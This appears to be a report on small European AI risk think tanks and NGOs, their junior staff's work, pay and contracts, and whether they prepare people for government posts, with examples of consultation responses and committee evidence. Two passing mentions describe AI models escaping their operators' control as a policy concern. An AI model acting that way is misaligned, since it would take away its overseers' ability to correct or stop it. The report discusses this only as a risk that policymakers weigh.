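# European AI Risk Think Tanks and NGOs as Training Grounds for Policy Staff

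## The organisations and the government bodies their staff join

A few small, mostly young think tanks and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in Europe work on the risks of artificial intelligence and try to bring their findings into law and government practice. Their employees write briefings for ministries, answer official consultations, sit on technical committees and meet decision-makers' advisers. Some later become officials or political advisers in the UK government, the institutions of the European Union or a national ministry. It is hard to establish whether the organisations prepared them for those jobs or only employed them beforehand.

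The usual argument for these organisations is that governments lack technical expertise. The Berlin think tank interface argues on its *About us* page that technologists can earn ten times more in the private sector than in the public one, that governments therefore lack people who understand the technology, and that companies and industry groups too often fill the gap. It gives no source for the tenfold figure and has an obvious interest in the argument. Still, the argument explains what these organisations think their purpose is, which is to offer officials technical advice from people who aren't selling anything.

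### Six organisations

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), in Westminster, is the closest of the six to the British state. Sophie Dannreuther and Angus Mercer left senior jobs in Whitehall to set it up in November 2019, according to Prospect's 2022 profile of Dannreuther, *The woman preparing the UK for extreme risks*. CLTR's focus has since narrowed. Its November 2025 advert for a *People Operations Manager* listed three policy areas: biosecurity, AI, and how governments manage extreme risks in general. By July 2026, its advert for a *Biosecurity Fellowship Manager* described the mission as resilience to "extreme AI and biological risks". The job board that carried both adverts listed CLTR as having 6 to 10 staff in the first and 21 to 50 in the second. Part of that increase is probably due to an out-of-date employer profile, so the later range is safer to use.

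CLTR mainly gives advice, much of it directly to officials. Its *Our Work* page for March to May 2024 lists a brief for the UK science and technology department on how developers of the most capable models should govern risk, six commentaries for the Cabinet Office on draft risk assessments, evidence to committees of both Houses of Parliament, and a briefing for Labour, then in opposition, on how a government might organise its risk management.

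The Ada Lovelace Institute in London is primarily a research organisation and calls itself a "non-academic research institute" in *Our funders*. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)*, the foundation, a charitable trust, established the institute in 2018 with partners including the Royal Society and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The institute studies how data and AI affect people, particularly in public services. Its total size is unclear, but an advert for an *Associate Director, Emerging Technology and Industry Practice* describes a team of four to eight researchers in that area.

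The Future Society is only partly European. Its head office is in Boston, it has an office in Brussels, and most of its small team works remotely, according to its August 2026 job advertisement, *AI Governance Roles, European Team* (2026). It says it has advised decision-makers since 2014. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of the organisation's entry in the EU's Transparency Register (the public database of bodies that try to influence the EU institutions), lists four people whose combined work on EU rules for AI equalled two full-time jobs. The Future Society combines advice with open advocacy and policy research. Recent titles in its *Research and insights* cover ways to verify an international agreement to slow AI development, channels for governments to warn each other of AI incidents, and Europe's dependence on foreign AI.

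The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels is larger and covers a much broader range of subjects. Two Dutch entrepreneurs, Steven Schuurman and Laurens de Groot, conceived it in 2021. It began work in Rotterdam a year later and made Brussels its headquarters in 2023, according to CFG's *Our mission*. It had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), but they cover neurotechnology, biotechnology and climate interventions as well as advanced AI. CFG calls itself a "think and do tank", meaning that it researches a question and then advocates an answer. Its best-known AI proposal is a "CERN for AI", a European research institution modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CFG credits its January 2025 report with helping to move the idea to the top of the EU's agenda, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already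 suggested it in 2024.

Of the six organisations, SaferAI has the narrowest subject, which is how the companies that build AI should manage its risks. Siméon Campos founded and runs it, and a speaker's biography, SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), places it in France. Its founding year and headcount are less clear. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) said that SaferAI advises governments, AI safety institutes and companies, and that it helped to write the risk framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. SaferAI also publishes ratings of how well leading AI developers manage risk, so it advises part of the industry it rates. One employee, James Gealy, helps to lead the drafting of a European standard on AI risk management, according to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. The head of policy, Chloé Touzet, came from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, and deals with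 policymakers in France and elsewhere, according to the profile *Chloé Touzet*. SaferAI combines research and advice, and does more technical work than the other five usually do.

The oldest of the six is interface, founded in 2008 after the financial crisis to bring government, business, academia and civil society together on public problems in general. It turned to technology in 2015, and in 2024 it dropped its German name, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, because its work had become European. It is still based in Berlin and says its team has grown, but gives no number. AI governance is one of its five programmes, alongside cybersecurity, platform regulation, computer chips, and surveillance and digital rights. Its staff publish analyses, speak at parliamentary hearings and brief politicians. They also criticise policies they consider ineffective, which a body dependent on government goodwill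 might avoid.

### The government bodies

In London, the obvious government body to join is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy. The move is a small one for CLTR staff, since in 2024 CLTR was advising several of the department's policy teams as they worked on regulating frontier AI (the most capable models).

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of DSIT and has changed its name twice. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation. Someone whose public profile lists all three names may therefore never have changed jobs.

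UK AISI, a research institution within a ministry, studies leading companies' models before their release. AISI's *Careers* invites applications from policy analysts and operations staff as well as researchers and engineers. Technical staff receive a "technical talent allowance" on top of a base salary, which gives some support to interface's argument about salaries. The typical think-tank employee writes policy papers and is more likely to join as an analyst.

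The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, created a demand for staff at the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act imposes duties according to the risk of a system's use and adds separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. The Commission's new work under the Act ranges from drafting guidance to testing models and penalising their makers, and it requires both legal and technical knowledge.

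Most of that work falls to the AI Office, which the Commission set up within its own administration in 2024. The Office can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their providers and impose sanctions. It also helps draw up codes of practice that detail how companies can meet their duties, and it supports the national authorities that apply the rest of the Act. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Office has more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists, and specialists in technology and policy.

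That number overstates the places open to people from organisations concerned with risk. To judge by their names, only two of the Office's six units, "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", deal mainly with the rules. The other four cover robotics, innovation, health and socially useful applications, and the Office has a second mandate to promote the use of AI in Europe. Many posts are also temporary. In a call of July 2026, the European Commission (2026) offered one-year contracts that could be extended to a total of six years. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a package of amendments to the Act, the "AI omnibus", and the negotiators reached a political agreement on it in May 2026, so anyone who had learned the Act from its original text had to relearn parts of it.

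Work in a Commissioner's cabinet is quite different. Each of the Commissioners, the politicians who head the Commission, has a personal team of political advisers called a cabinet. These advisers follow the files that matter to the Commissioner, negotiate with other cabinets and meet outsiders who want something. There are few of them, and outsiders meet the same ones repeatedly. LobbyFacts lists seven meetings between The Future Society and cabinet members from August 2022 to June 2024. Two share a date, a subject and an attendee, and are probably one meeting listed twice. The other five all concerned the AI Act, and one adviser, Werner Stengg, attended four of them. The list leaves out meetings with less senior Commission staff, so The Future Society may have had wider contact with the Commission.

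Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) also have advisers, in offices of a few people each. An adviser to an MEP who negotiates a law may read every amendment to it and draft several, which makes the job attractive to someone who has spent two years writing about that law from outside. In its annual report, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) quotes Kai Zenner, adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, as saying that digital policymaking desperately needs foresight, the systematic study of possible futures, and that nobody else was applying it there. The quotation is decent evidence that the two sides know each other, but because CFG chose it, it is weak evidence of what MEPs' offices in general think of CFG.

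### Think tanks, campaigners and two kinds of concern

Think tanks mainly produce analysis and advice for decision-makers, while campaigning NGOs mainly press for decisions they already favour, often in public and with allies. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, an open letter about the AI omnibus, is a good example of campaigning. Under the original AI Act, a company whose system is on the list of high-risk uses can exempt itself from the resulting duties if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, but it must register the exemption in a public database. The omnibus proposal removed the duty to register. The signatories urged legislators to restore it by rejecting three numbered paragraphs of the proposal, and they used real legal analysis solely to support that demand.

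The six organisations also do some campaigning. CFG says it "pressed" for biosecurity rules, and The Future Society asks its analysts to help with advocacy. Official labels don't settle which organisations are think tanks and which are campaign groups. The EU's register lists The Future Society as an NGO. The German parliament's lobby register lists the think tank interface as a private organisation with charitable status (Bundestag, *interface*, 2026) and ControlAI, which campaigns for binding limits on advanced AI, as an NGO (Bundestag, 2026). ControlAI's declared aim in Germany is to build up safety standards and oversight for such systems (Bundestag, *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* ["Safe AI development"], 2026), which could also be the aim of an advisory think tank. The two kinds of organisation differ in how they spend their time, so it makes more sense to ask what share of an organisation's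 work is campaigning than whether it campaigns at all.

Organisations also differ in which harms they worry about. Frontier-risk organisations work mainly on severe harms from the most capable AI models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control. SaferAI and CLTR's AI team are examples, and The Future Society has been one since 2023, when it turned to advanced AI systems. AI ethics organisations work mainly on the present effects of AI on rights, fairness and public services, such as a welfare office's software wrongly flagging claimants as fraudsters. AlgorithmWatch, a German NGO, is an example. EDRi (2026), a Brussels association of more than 50 digital rights groups, works from a similar concern with human rights in technology law.

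An organisation's focus on frontier risk or ethics does not determine whether it campaigns. ControlAI campaigns on frontier risk, for example, and the Ada Lovelace Institute researches the social effects of AI.

Ada also fits neither class neatly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *About Us* lists four objectives for 2025 to 2028. Two concern the effects of AI on people and public services, which is the ethics agenda. Another is to "evaluate and inform incentives for managing AI risks", which could describe a project at SaferAI. The boundary is unclear for other organisations too. CFG's AI programme examines how much an AI system should decide for itself, in matters from welfare eligibility to military targeting. An older description of CLTR, in *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, includes "unethical uses of AI" among the risks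 CLTR covers. The work of interface on chips and cybersecurity falls outside both classes. The two classes are still useful because they correspond to different funders and professional circles, but a person who moves between them may have changed subject less than the labels suggest.

### What "training ground" would have to mean

Calling these organisations "training grounds" implies that they teach skills government work requires, that their staff move into government, and that the moves happen because of the training. The last claim is the strongest, and proving the first two would not establish it. A person could learn to write excellent briefings at a think tank and join DSIT a year later, but have been hired for their law degree.

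A list of duties is weak evidence that an organisation teaches policy skills, because an analyst hired to draft consultation responses may already have known how to do it. Better evidence would compare the same person's work at the beginning and end of a year, or come from an official who supervised former think-tank staff alongside other recruits. The skills also have to be useful in government. Writing a forty-page public report takes rather different abilities from writing a two-page note that a minister must act on by the evening, and practice in one may not help much with the other.

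Testing the claim that staff move into government requires career traces, which are records of a person's successive jobs compiled from public pages. It also requires the total number of people who have left each organisation, because five former employees in government would be remarkable out of eight leavers but not out of sixty. Organisations have good reason to mention a colleague who joined the AI Office and little reason to mention one who joined a consultancy, so a collection of known cases will lean towards moves into government. People also move in the other direction, as CLTR's founders did from Whitehall and SaferAI's head of policy did from an intergovernmental organisation. If a former civil servant spends two years at a think tank and then goes back, the trace shows a move into government, but it would be odd to credit the think tank with turning that person into an official.

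To show that a fellowship leads people into government, the evidence has to address what would have happened to the same people without it. In an invented example, a fellowship accepts 20 of 200 applicants, and 10 of those 20 later work in government. If 8 of the 20 applicants who just missed selection also work in government, the fellowship's effect is about two people, not ten, and with groups this small even that difference could be chance.

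One rival explanation in that example is selection, meaning that people who want a government career, and are good enough to get one, apply to think tanks in the first place. Another is demand, since almost anyone who already knew the AI Act, wherever they had learned it, became more employable when the Commission had to staff a new AI Office. Comparing people with the same legal knowledge but different employers would help to separate the two effects.

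Personal contacts are hard to classify as training. The Future Society's staff met the same cabinet adviser four times in nine months, and someone who has made a good impression in four meetings has an advantage over a stranger with identical skills. Whether this supports the "training ground" idea depends on what counts as training. A narrow definition covers only skills, which makes contacts a competing cause of hiring. A broader one includes learning who decides what in Brussels and becoming known to them, which is a large part of what a junior employee gets from the job. The narrow definition is better for testing the claim, because a skill remains useful to the public wherever the person works, while an introduction mostly affects which candidate gets the post.

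Few organisations of this size could run a proper comparison to test their training, and their influence on policy is about as hard to measure. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges this and treats its work as one contribution alongside those of other actors. A better test of training is sometimes possible, because selection produces a list of rejected applicants who could be followed up. CLTR's advert for a manager of its pilot biosecurity fellowship asks for a formal evaluation with success criteria and metrics, and later a long-term evaluation, but does not mention following up rejected applicants.

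## What job adverts say junior staff do and learn

Job adverts are the most readily available evidence of what junior staff in these organisations do. They are more reliable about tasks than about learning, because employers have little reason to invent duties but an obvious reason to promise mentoring. "Junior" covers a wide range, from a student assistant in Berlin earning some money alongside a degree to a policy researcher in London who may already have worked for several years.

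### Recurring tasks

Junior staff typically follow legislation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy Researcher (UK Public Policy)* (2025) includes daily monitoring of AI policy news, parliamentary debates and regulatory updates among the duties. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations wanted a public affairs intern to follow European Parliament debates, summarise them and pick out what mattered to its neurotechnology team. Tracking a single bill means reading each batch of amendments, working out which ones would change the law's effect, noting who proposed them and warning colleagues before a vote. This work trains a person to read legal text fast and find the few parts that matter, a skill that ministries and MEPs' offices also need.

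A two-page brief for a decision-maker has room for the problem, what is at stake, an option or two and a recommendation, so the writer has to leave out most of what they know. In The Future Society's August 2026 advert, analysts, the lowest of three grades, draft briefings, memos and comment letters. The application form tests this skill. Candidates explain how the EU could contribute to governing frontier AI beyond Europe, with a suggested limit of 300 words, and must assume that the final goal is an international agency that prohibits unsafe training. Many people in AI policy would reject that assumption, but arguing well from a premise someone else has chosen is also a large part of an official's job.

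Juniors also prepare senior colleagues for meetings. The *Student Assistant (m/f/d) "AI Workforce & Innovation" (Remote)* at interface writes briefings that give colleagues background and talking points, and CFG's intern drafts speaking points for each engagement. A useful note covers who the other person is, what they have said on the subject, what the director wants from them and which awkward question is likely. This task may transfer best, since officials write the same kind of note for ministers and Commissioners.

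Some contact with officials happens at workshops, which are often closed so that participants can speak without being quoted in the press. CLTR has held workshops with DSIT and civil society groups on how geopolitical changes affect the UK's approach to AI legislation, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *AI Policy Manager / Senior AI Policy Manager*. Junior staff mostly handle the invitations, background material, notes and follow-up. The hard part is recording a disagreement in terms that both sides would accept. The events also take plenty of organising. The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) reports more than 650 guests at events and receptions in Brussels in 2025.

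CFG's intern maintains a database of relevant people and analyses their interests and likely positions. The intern learns who matters and keeps that knowledge after leaving.

Other duties, such as fundraising, do little to prepare junior staff for a ministry, because few officials write grant applications. CFG's intern helps draft grant proposals, and in early 2026 interface sought a policy researcher for its AI programme who would also help with fundraising.

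A few posts are mainly technical. The Ada Lovelace Institute's advert for a *Research Assistant (Emerging Technology and Industry Practice)* describes work on better ways to measure how AI systems perform in real use. Applicants need strong skills in data science, machine learning or computational social science, so the institute seems to recruit technical ability more than teach it, though the assistant could learn how to turn technical results into policy. SaferAI's standards researcher drafts technical standards, according to a listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. The board lists "skill-building" among the job's benefits, but that is the board's own label, attached to a machine-written summary.

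### From a request to a published brief

A composite of several adverts and one real brief shows roughly how these tasks fit together. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) completed the real brief, on risk governance, for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in spring 2024. CLTR meant it to inform future regulation and improve AI companies' own practices, and was still editing it for publication after completing it for the department.

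Suppose an official asks for such a brief. CLTR's policy manager accepts such a request only if it is valuable and fits CLTR's own priorities. The manager decides which question the brief will answer and how long the work should take. An assistant then searches the literature and writes short summaries of it, as interface's students do. The manager interviews experts or holds a workshop, and the assistant takes notes. Someone with duties like those of Ada's policy researcher checks every factual statement in the draft and proofreads it. The manager then takes the finished brief to the officials and answers their questions.

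The duties in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Operations Associate* advert from June 2026 include working with editors and designers and logging the unit's activity and impact.

The assistant in this sequence handles most of the material but may miss the two most instructive moments, when someone decides what the official needs to know and when the official reacts to the answer. This will vary between employers. At The Future Society, for example, Analysts attend meetings, though more senior staff manage the relationships.

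### Experience, contracts and pay

Contracts differ far more than tasks do. CLTR's operations associates get permanent posts. The Centre for Future Generations' (CFG) *Biotechnology Policy Officer* offered a twelve-month freelance contract, and CFG had confirmed funding for only three of the five days a week. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy Researcher* and *Researcher* (2025) both offered two-year contracts with the same starting salary. In the table, a dash means the advert gives no detail.

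| Post | Main tasks | Experience | Contract | Pay | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, research assistant (2026) | AI evaluation, case studies, workshops | Degree-level research and data skills | – | – | London, hybrid |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, policy researcher (2025) | Monitoring, drafting, workshops | Policy research or legal analysis | Two years | From £41,767 a year | London, hybrid |
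| The Future Society, Analyst (2026) | Research, drafting, tracking rules, events | 0–2 years | Full-time employee | €53,900 a year | Remote in Europe, or Brussels |
| interface, student assistant (2026) | Summaries, meeting briefings, events | University enrolment | Up to two years | €1,257 a month for 20 hours a week | Remote in Germany |
| interface, policy researcher (2026) | Data analysis, drafting, interviews | Work on AI, markets and policy; good German | Two years, perhaps then permanent | €45,600–52,800 a year | Berlin or remote in Germany |
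| Centre for Future Generations, intern (2025) | Contacts, speaking points, debate summaries | Bachelor's degree, ideally a master's | Six months | Paid | Brussels |
| Centre for Future Generations, policy officer (2025) | Outreach, events, project management | Record of engaging senior people | Twelve months, freelance | €400 a day | Brussels, hybrid |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, operations associate (2026) | Diary, publications, grant proposals | Operations or administration | Permanent | About £55,000 a year | London, hybrid |
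| Effective Altruism listing, SaferAI standards researcher | Drafting standards, committee meetings | – | Full-time | "Competitive" | Paris, London or remote |

The requirements in the experience column weaken the case that these organisations are training grounds. Ada's policy researcher must already know how government consultations, regulation and Parliament work, and must have done policy research or legal analysis. Someone who meets these requirements has learned much of what a ministry would want before joining Ada. The Future Society expects its Associates, one grade above Analyst, to have two to five years' experience but only one or two of them in AI governance, so it evidently expects other employers to have done part of the training.

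The claim is more plausible for the most junior posts. The Future Society accepts Analysts with no experience, and interface takes students from any field. But employers can be selective even for these posts. In a 2025 advert for a *Student assistant in AI Governance Industrial Policy (m/f/d)*, a job of at most twelve hours a week, interface asked for near-native English, working French and German, and earlier research experience.

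CFG's policy plan says it pays staff in line with sector standards, but it is hard to see what those standards are. An Analyst at The Future Society with no experience earns more than interface's policy researcher at the top of the scale. CLTR pays an operations associate well above the starting salary of Ada's policy researcher. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Executive Assistant* also offers slightly more than that starting salary, at the equivalent of £43,000 for full-time work. The interface student's monthly pay works out at about €14.50 an hour. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a large Brussels think tank outside the six, offered €850 to €1,200 a month in its *Intern on AI policy (GRID Unit)* (2026). Low entry-level pay probably affects who can afford to start, and so who later enters government with think tank experience.

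CLTR's adverts separate junior work from policy work unusually clearly. The operations advert says the job is probably wrong for anyone who wants to move into policy research, which rules out, at least on paper, the old route of starting in administration and moving across. The AI policy manager's job pays £65,388 to £93,723 and requires experience in research, policy or advocacy, as well as the ability to build relationships with officials independently.

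### Time to teach

Most of the employers promise some support for learning. CLTR gives its operations associates £3,000 a year and up to five paid days for learning. Its *Communications Associate* advert makes the same offer, so this looks like a general staff benefit rather than a course in policy work. Ada offers coaching, mentoring and reading days. At interface, policy researchers get a training budget and up to three coaching sessions a year, though interface says the coaching is for well-being and healthy collaboration. CFG names the intern's mentor, who also directs its neurotechnology work.

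A small team can provide a training budget more easily than an experienced colleague with time to go through a bad draft, and the adverts give some reason to doubt that junior staff get that help. The Future Society's Senior Associates are likely to manage Analysts but don't need management experience. Its staff work in different places and must all be free for calls between 4pm and 6pm UTC, which is early evening in Brussels. The same advert, for policy staff, includes a paragraph about building up the communications function, apparently left over from another vacancy, so the exact wording of such documents is not entirely reliable.

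Short contracts limit how much of the policy process junior staff can see. The EU's negotiators took about six months to reach a political agreement on the AI omnibus, so an intern could just about have followed it from proposal to deal, but the AI Act took more than three years. The same limit applies to the four-to-six-month placements that the Talos Network, a fellowship programme, arranges at The Future Society, CFG and elsewhere. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) also advertised for an *AI policy researcher (contractor)* at roughly £50 to £70 an hour, for spells that could be as short as a few days, which is too short for training.

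One advantage of small teams is that juniors get serious work early. SaferAI tells applicants that it is still at an early stage and that any colleague can significantly shape the organisation. Juniors can learn a great deal from this work, provided someone points out their mistakes.

### A parliamentary secretariat with one junior post

One example of a junior post in a very small team was at the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. All-party groups are informal groups of MPs and peers with a shared interest, and this one relied on an outside secretariat for its daily work. It covered long-term policy and national risks in general, not AI in particular. Sam Hilton, who had a background in charities and the civil service, ran the secretariat from 2019 and later reviewed the group's record in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, writing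 as weeatquince (2025).

Hilton and a colleague, Caroline Baylon, began with about £30,000. Hilton worked four days a week, and Baylon worked one alongside a full-time job elsewhere. After a good first year and some successful fundraising, they hired Natasha Brian as a full-time junior in April 2020. The secretariat organised events for parliamentarians, wrote a report on risk management, worked on a Future Generations Bill and interviewed senior decision-makers for an inquiry into long-term policymaking. Membership rose from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021.

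The group then ran short of money. Hilton had tried and failed to raise enough to expand, mainly to do more policy research. According to the EA Forum's entry *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, the group had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by June 2022. Part of that money probably arrived after the shortage in January 2021, since the entry cites a funding round from that year. The grants seem to have been irregular, and enough to sustain a tiny staff but not a larger one.

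In February 2021 Hilton received another job offer and cut back to one day a week to manage Brian. Brian, the group's only full-time employee, now had two senior colleagues who each worked there one day a week. The work was substantial, comprising a campaign for the bill and a plan to review bills before Parliament for their long-term effects. Brian is also named first on the group's public report for that year, *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021), though the names are in alphabetical order. Brian resigned in March 2022. Hilton gives no reason and does not describe what Brian learned, so the case is evidence of early responsibility and thin supervision, but not of their effect on a junior's skills.

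Baylon took over full-time in late 2022, had a family emergency in early 2024 and had no steady funding to pay for cover. The group lost its registration that March and resumed events only in November 2025. The inquiry was never published, although the draft was nearly final. A junior who spends a year on such a project learns from it but has no published report to show the next employer.

Hilton is still proud of the results, and credits the group with helping to bring about a House of Lords committee on risk in 2020 and a government promise in 2021 to review how it assesses risk. Five years on, Hilton found incremental improvements but no transformation, and concluded that more specific demands might have achieved more. Hilton also thinks policy organisations report their impact badly, often by counting meetings and newspaper mentions. Junior staff keep records of this kind. The Future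 Society's Analysts track engagement with outsiders, and CLTR's operations associates log what their unit has done.

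## Consultation responses and parliamentary evidence

Junior staff's drafting work includes consultation responses for a ministry or the European Commission and written evidence for parliamentary committees. The recipients publish many of these submissions, so outsiders can compare what an organisation asked for with what happened later. The submissions are good evidence of what an organisation can produce, but much weaker evidence of what any one employee learned there.

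### Select committee inquiries

Select committees are groups of MPs, peers or both that examine government policy. A committee usually chooses a topic, invites written evidence, questions witnesses in person and publishes a report with recommendations, according to UK Parliament's *Guidance for giving evidence to a House of Commons select committee*. The government should reply within two months, but it doesn't have to agree.

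The Joint Committee on Human Rights followed this pattern when it examined whether existing law protects people's rights from AI. It accepted written evidence from 25 July to 5 September 2025, according to *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025) by ECNL, an NGO that responded. The committee received more than 70 submissions. Its members then questioned academics, campaigners, regulators, technology companies and the minister for AI over ten public sessions, according to the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the committee in October 2025 about gaps in what UK regulators cover, Computer Weekly reported.

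Members also base questions on written evidence. In the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' February session with the minister, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a member questions the minister about the department's own submission.

The committee published its report on 14 September 2026, a year after the deadline for evidence. The report contains 59 numbered findings, including 20 formal recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The main recommendations are for a dedicated AI Bill and an independent regulator. The committee also wants to prohibit very powerful systems that could escape human control, which is surprising for a human rights inquiry and close to what some frontier-risk campaigners want. Its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights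 risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), omits this proposal.

Committees generally want new material. According to UK Parliament, the Public Accounts Committee's 2024 call for evidence on the use of AI in government, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) answered, excluded anything already published elsewhere. The British Academy of Management warns academics that even publicising a submission on social media before the committee accepts it can disqualify it. A think tank therefore has to turn its research into a new document that fits the committee's questions, and a junior colleague who knows the research is an obvious choice for the job.

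That colleague may get little feedback. Committees consider everything they receive but may not reply to the sender, according to Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *Select committees currently accepting written evidence (compiled 5 August 2025)* (2025). Someone who wrote to the human rights committee in September 2025 could wait a year for its report and still not know whether the submission was useful.

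### Consultations by ministries and the Commission

A select committee can only recommend, whereas a ministry that consults is usually preparing to act. A recent example is the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025), which covers police use of facial recognition and other biometrics. The Home Office, which will write the policy, published its questions on 4 December 2025, accepted answers until 12 February 2026, met interested groups in the meantime and promised a response paper within 12 weeks.

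The European Commission often consults in two stages. It first issues a call for evidence, a short document that sets out its understanding of a problem, some possible solutions, the department in charge and a timetable. A longer public consultation follows, usually with a questionnaire. The Commission's *European Biotech Act*, for example, is a call for evidence on a law to support the biotechnology industry. The call ran from 14 May to 11 June 2025 and the consultation closed on 10 November, according to the National Law Review's *EC Begins Public Consultation on Biotech Act* (2025).

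The European Biotech Act was originally expected in the third quarter of 2026, but the Commission proposed a first act, mainly on health, in December 2025. It told the European Parliament that it had split the law in two because health was urgent (European Commission, 2026). In its *Submission to the public consultation for the European Biotech Act*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) asked for shared pilot plants, investment in production capacity that could switch to emergencies, and rules suited to AI-run manufacturing. Officials had only a few weeks between the end of the consultation and the proposal, so these ideas probably came too late to change the first act much. CFG has since sent four priorities for the second act in its *Submission to the Call for Evidence for the EU Biotech Act II*.

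Consultations under the AI Act can be narrower and more technical. In 2024 the AI Office asked about general-purpose models through an online form with compulsory fields. *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024) is a copy of that form completed by Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group. In 2025 the European Commission invited comments by 22 May on guidelines for the same models. The guidelines are not binding, but they explain how the Commission will interpret the rules it enforces. Answering such questions is quite close to the AI Office's own work, so it is probably better preparation for a job there than writing a general report on AI.

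Contributors usually can't see how much influence their answers had. For a strategy on fairness between generations, European Commission staff summarised the feedback by theme, with phrases such as "some calls also underlined", and the Commission's research service ran a separate series of discussions. Contributors may recognise an idea in the summary but can't tell whose version the officials read.

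### What a good submission contains

Officials have to sort dozens or hundreds of responses, so a submission should follow their questions. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2026) did this in its response to the Home Office. Its table of contents gives the question numbers each part answers, so an official collecting views on question 5 can go straight to the right page.

Each point should then make one request, support it with evidence, propose wording and name whoever must act. Suppose a committee asks whether existing law deals adequately with failures of AI systems. A strong answer (invented here) starts with "No", describes a recent incident that the developer had no legal duty to report, and asks the minister for AI to add a clause to the promised AI Bill: "A developer must notify the AI Security Institute of a serious incident within three days." This is stronger than saying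 that incident reporting deserves more attention, because it gives officials a clause to discuss, even if they object to "serious" or "three days".

Naming who must act requires up-to-date knowledge of government. In July 2026 a new prime minister moved the AI brief to the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Evidence from September 2025 that asked DSIT to act therefore named a ministry that no longer existed, at least under that name, when the human rights committee reported.

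The University of Sussex's *How to work with select committees* recommends using the same two or three core messages in the written summary and any later appearance in person, so that the committee can link the two. This is hard for a think tank with five programme teams that each want a paragraph in the submission.

Academic habits also make it harder to write a good submission. A submission answers a question that somebody else chose, puts the request first and is useful only if the recipient can act on it, whereas a paper normally starts from a gap in the literature, explains its method at length and earns credit for being new. Lancaster University's *Submit evidence to parliamentary committees* tells academics to avoid jargon and acronyms and not to be too academic. Some academics adapt well. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence*, Mestre, Iusmen and colleagues used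 the committee's questions as headings and numbered their paragraphs. By contrast, *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* runs to 37 pages, though its requests are concrete, including a reversed burden of proof for people who allege discrimination by an algorithm.

### A UK example: CLTR's requests since 2022

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has made related requests several times. Its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* summarises evidence that its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, co-authored for a Commons committee in November 2022. CLTR says it gave the Public Accounts Committee recommendations on clearer roles and incident reporting in spring 2024. Its September 2025 report on AI emergencies, summarised by Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon, was not a submission but contains its most specific recent requests.

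*Guardrails for growth*, which the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, is a good document to check submissions against. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety and makes recommendations on each.

| CLTR's request | Year | Grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build up bodies that supply expertise and find gaps in regulation | 2022 | Partly adopted | The government founded what is now UK AISI in 2023. The committee praises its expertise but notes that it is not a regulator. |
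| Consider broader regulation that anticipates extreme risks | 2022 | Adopted by the committee, not in law | The committee proposes new legislation, possibly including a duty on developers to prevent harm. |
| Clarify roles in managing the risks of AI in government | 2024 | Absent | The ten gaps mainly concern developers, not the government's own use of AI. |
| Make AI companies report serious incidents to the government | 2025 | Adopted by the committee, not in law | The lack of mandatory reporting is one of the ten gaps. |
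| Publish a national AI security strategy | 2025 | Partly adopted | The committee wants a strategy for how AI laws fit together, which is narrower. |

The result looks good for CLTR, but the grading favours vague requests. CLTR asked the government to "consider" broader regulation, which almost any later proposal for an AI law would match. The grade also depends on the date of the request, because the government promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024. The same request made a year later would have earned only "already planned". CLTR asked before the promise, so it was not copying it.

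None of the five requests has produced a law. The committee's report states that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and the government's reply isn't due until January 2027.

### An EU example: CFG and fairness between generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote its *Submission to the EU Intergenerational Fairness Strategy* for one particular document, the Commission's planned strategy, so the submission is easier to trace. It makes thirteen requests. Six concern how the EU governs itself, two concern AI directly, and the other five range from climate to mental health. The table covers the eight requests on EU governance and AI.

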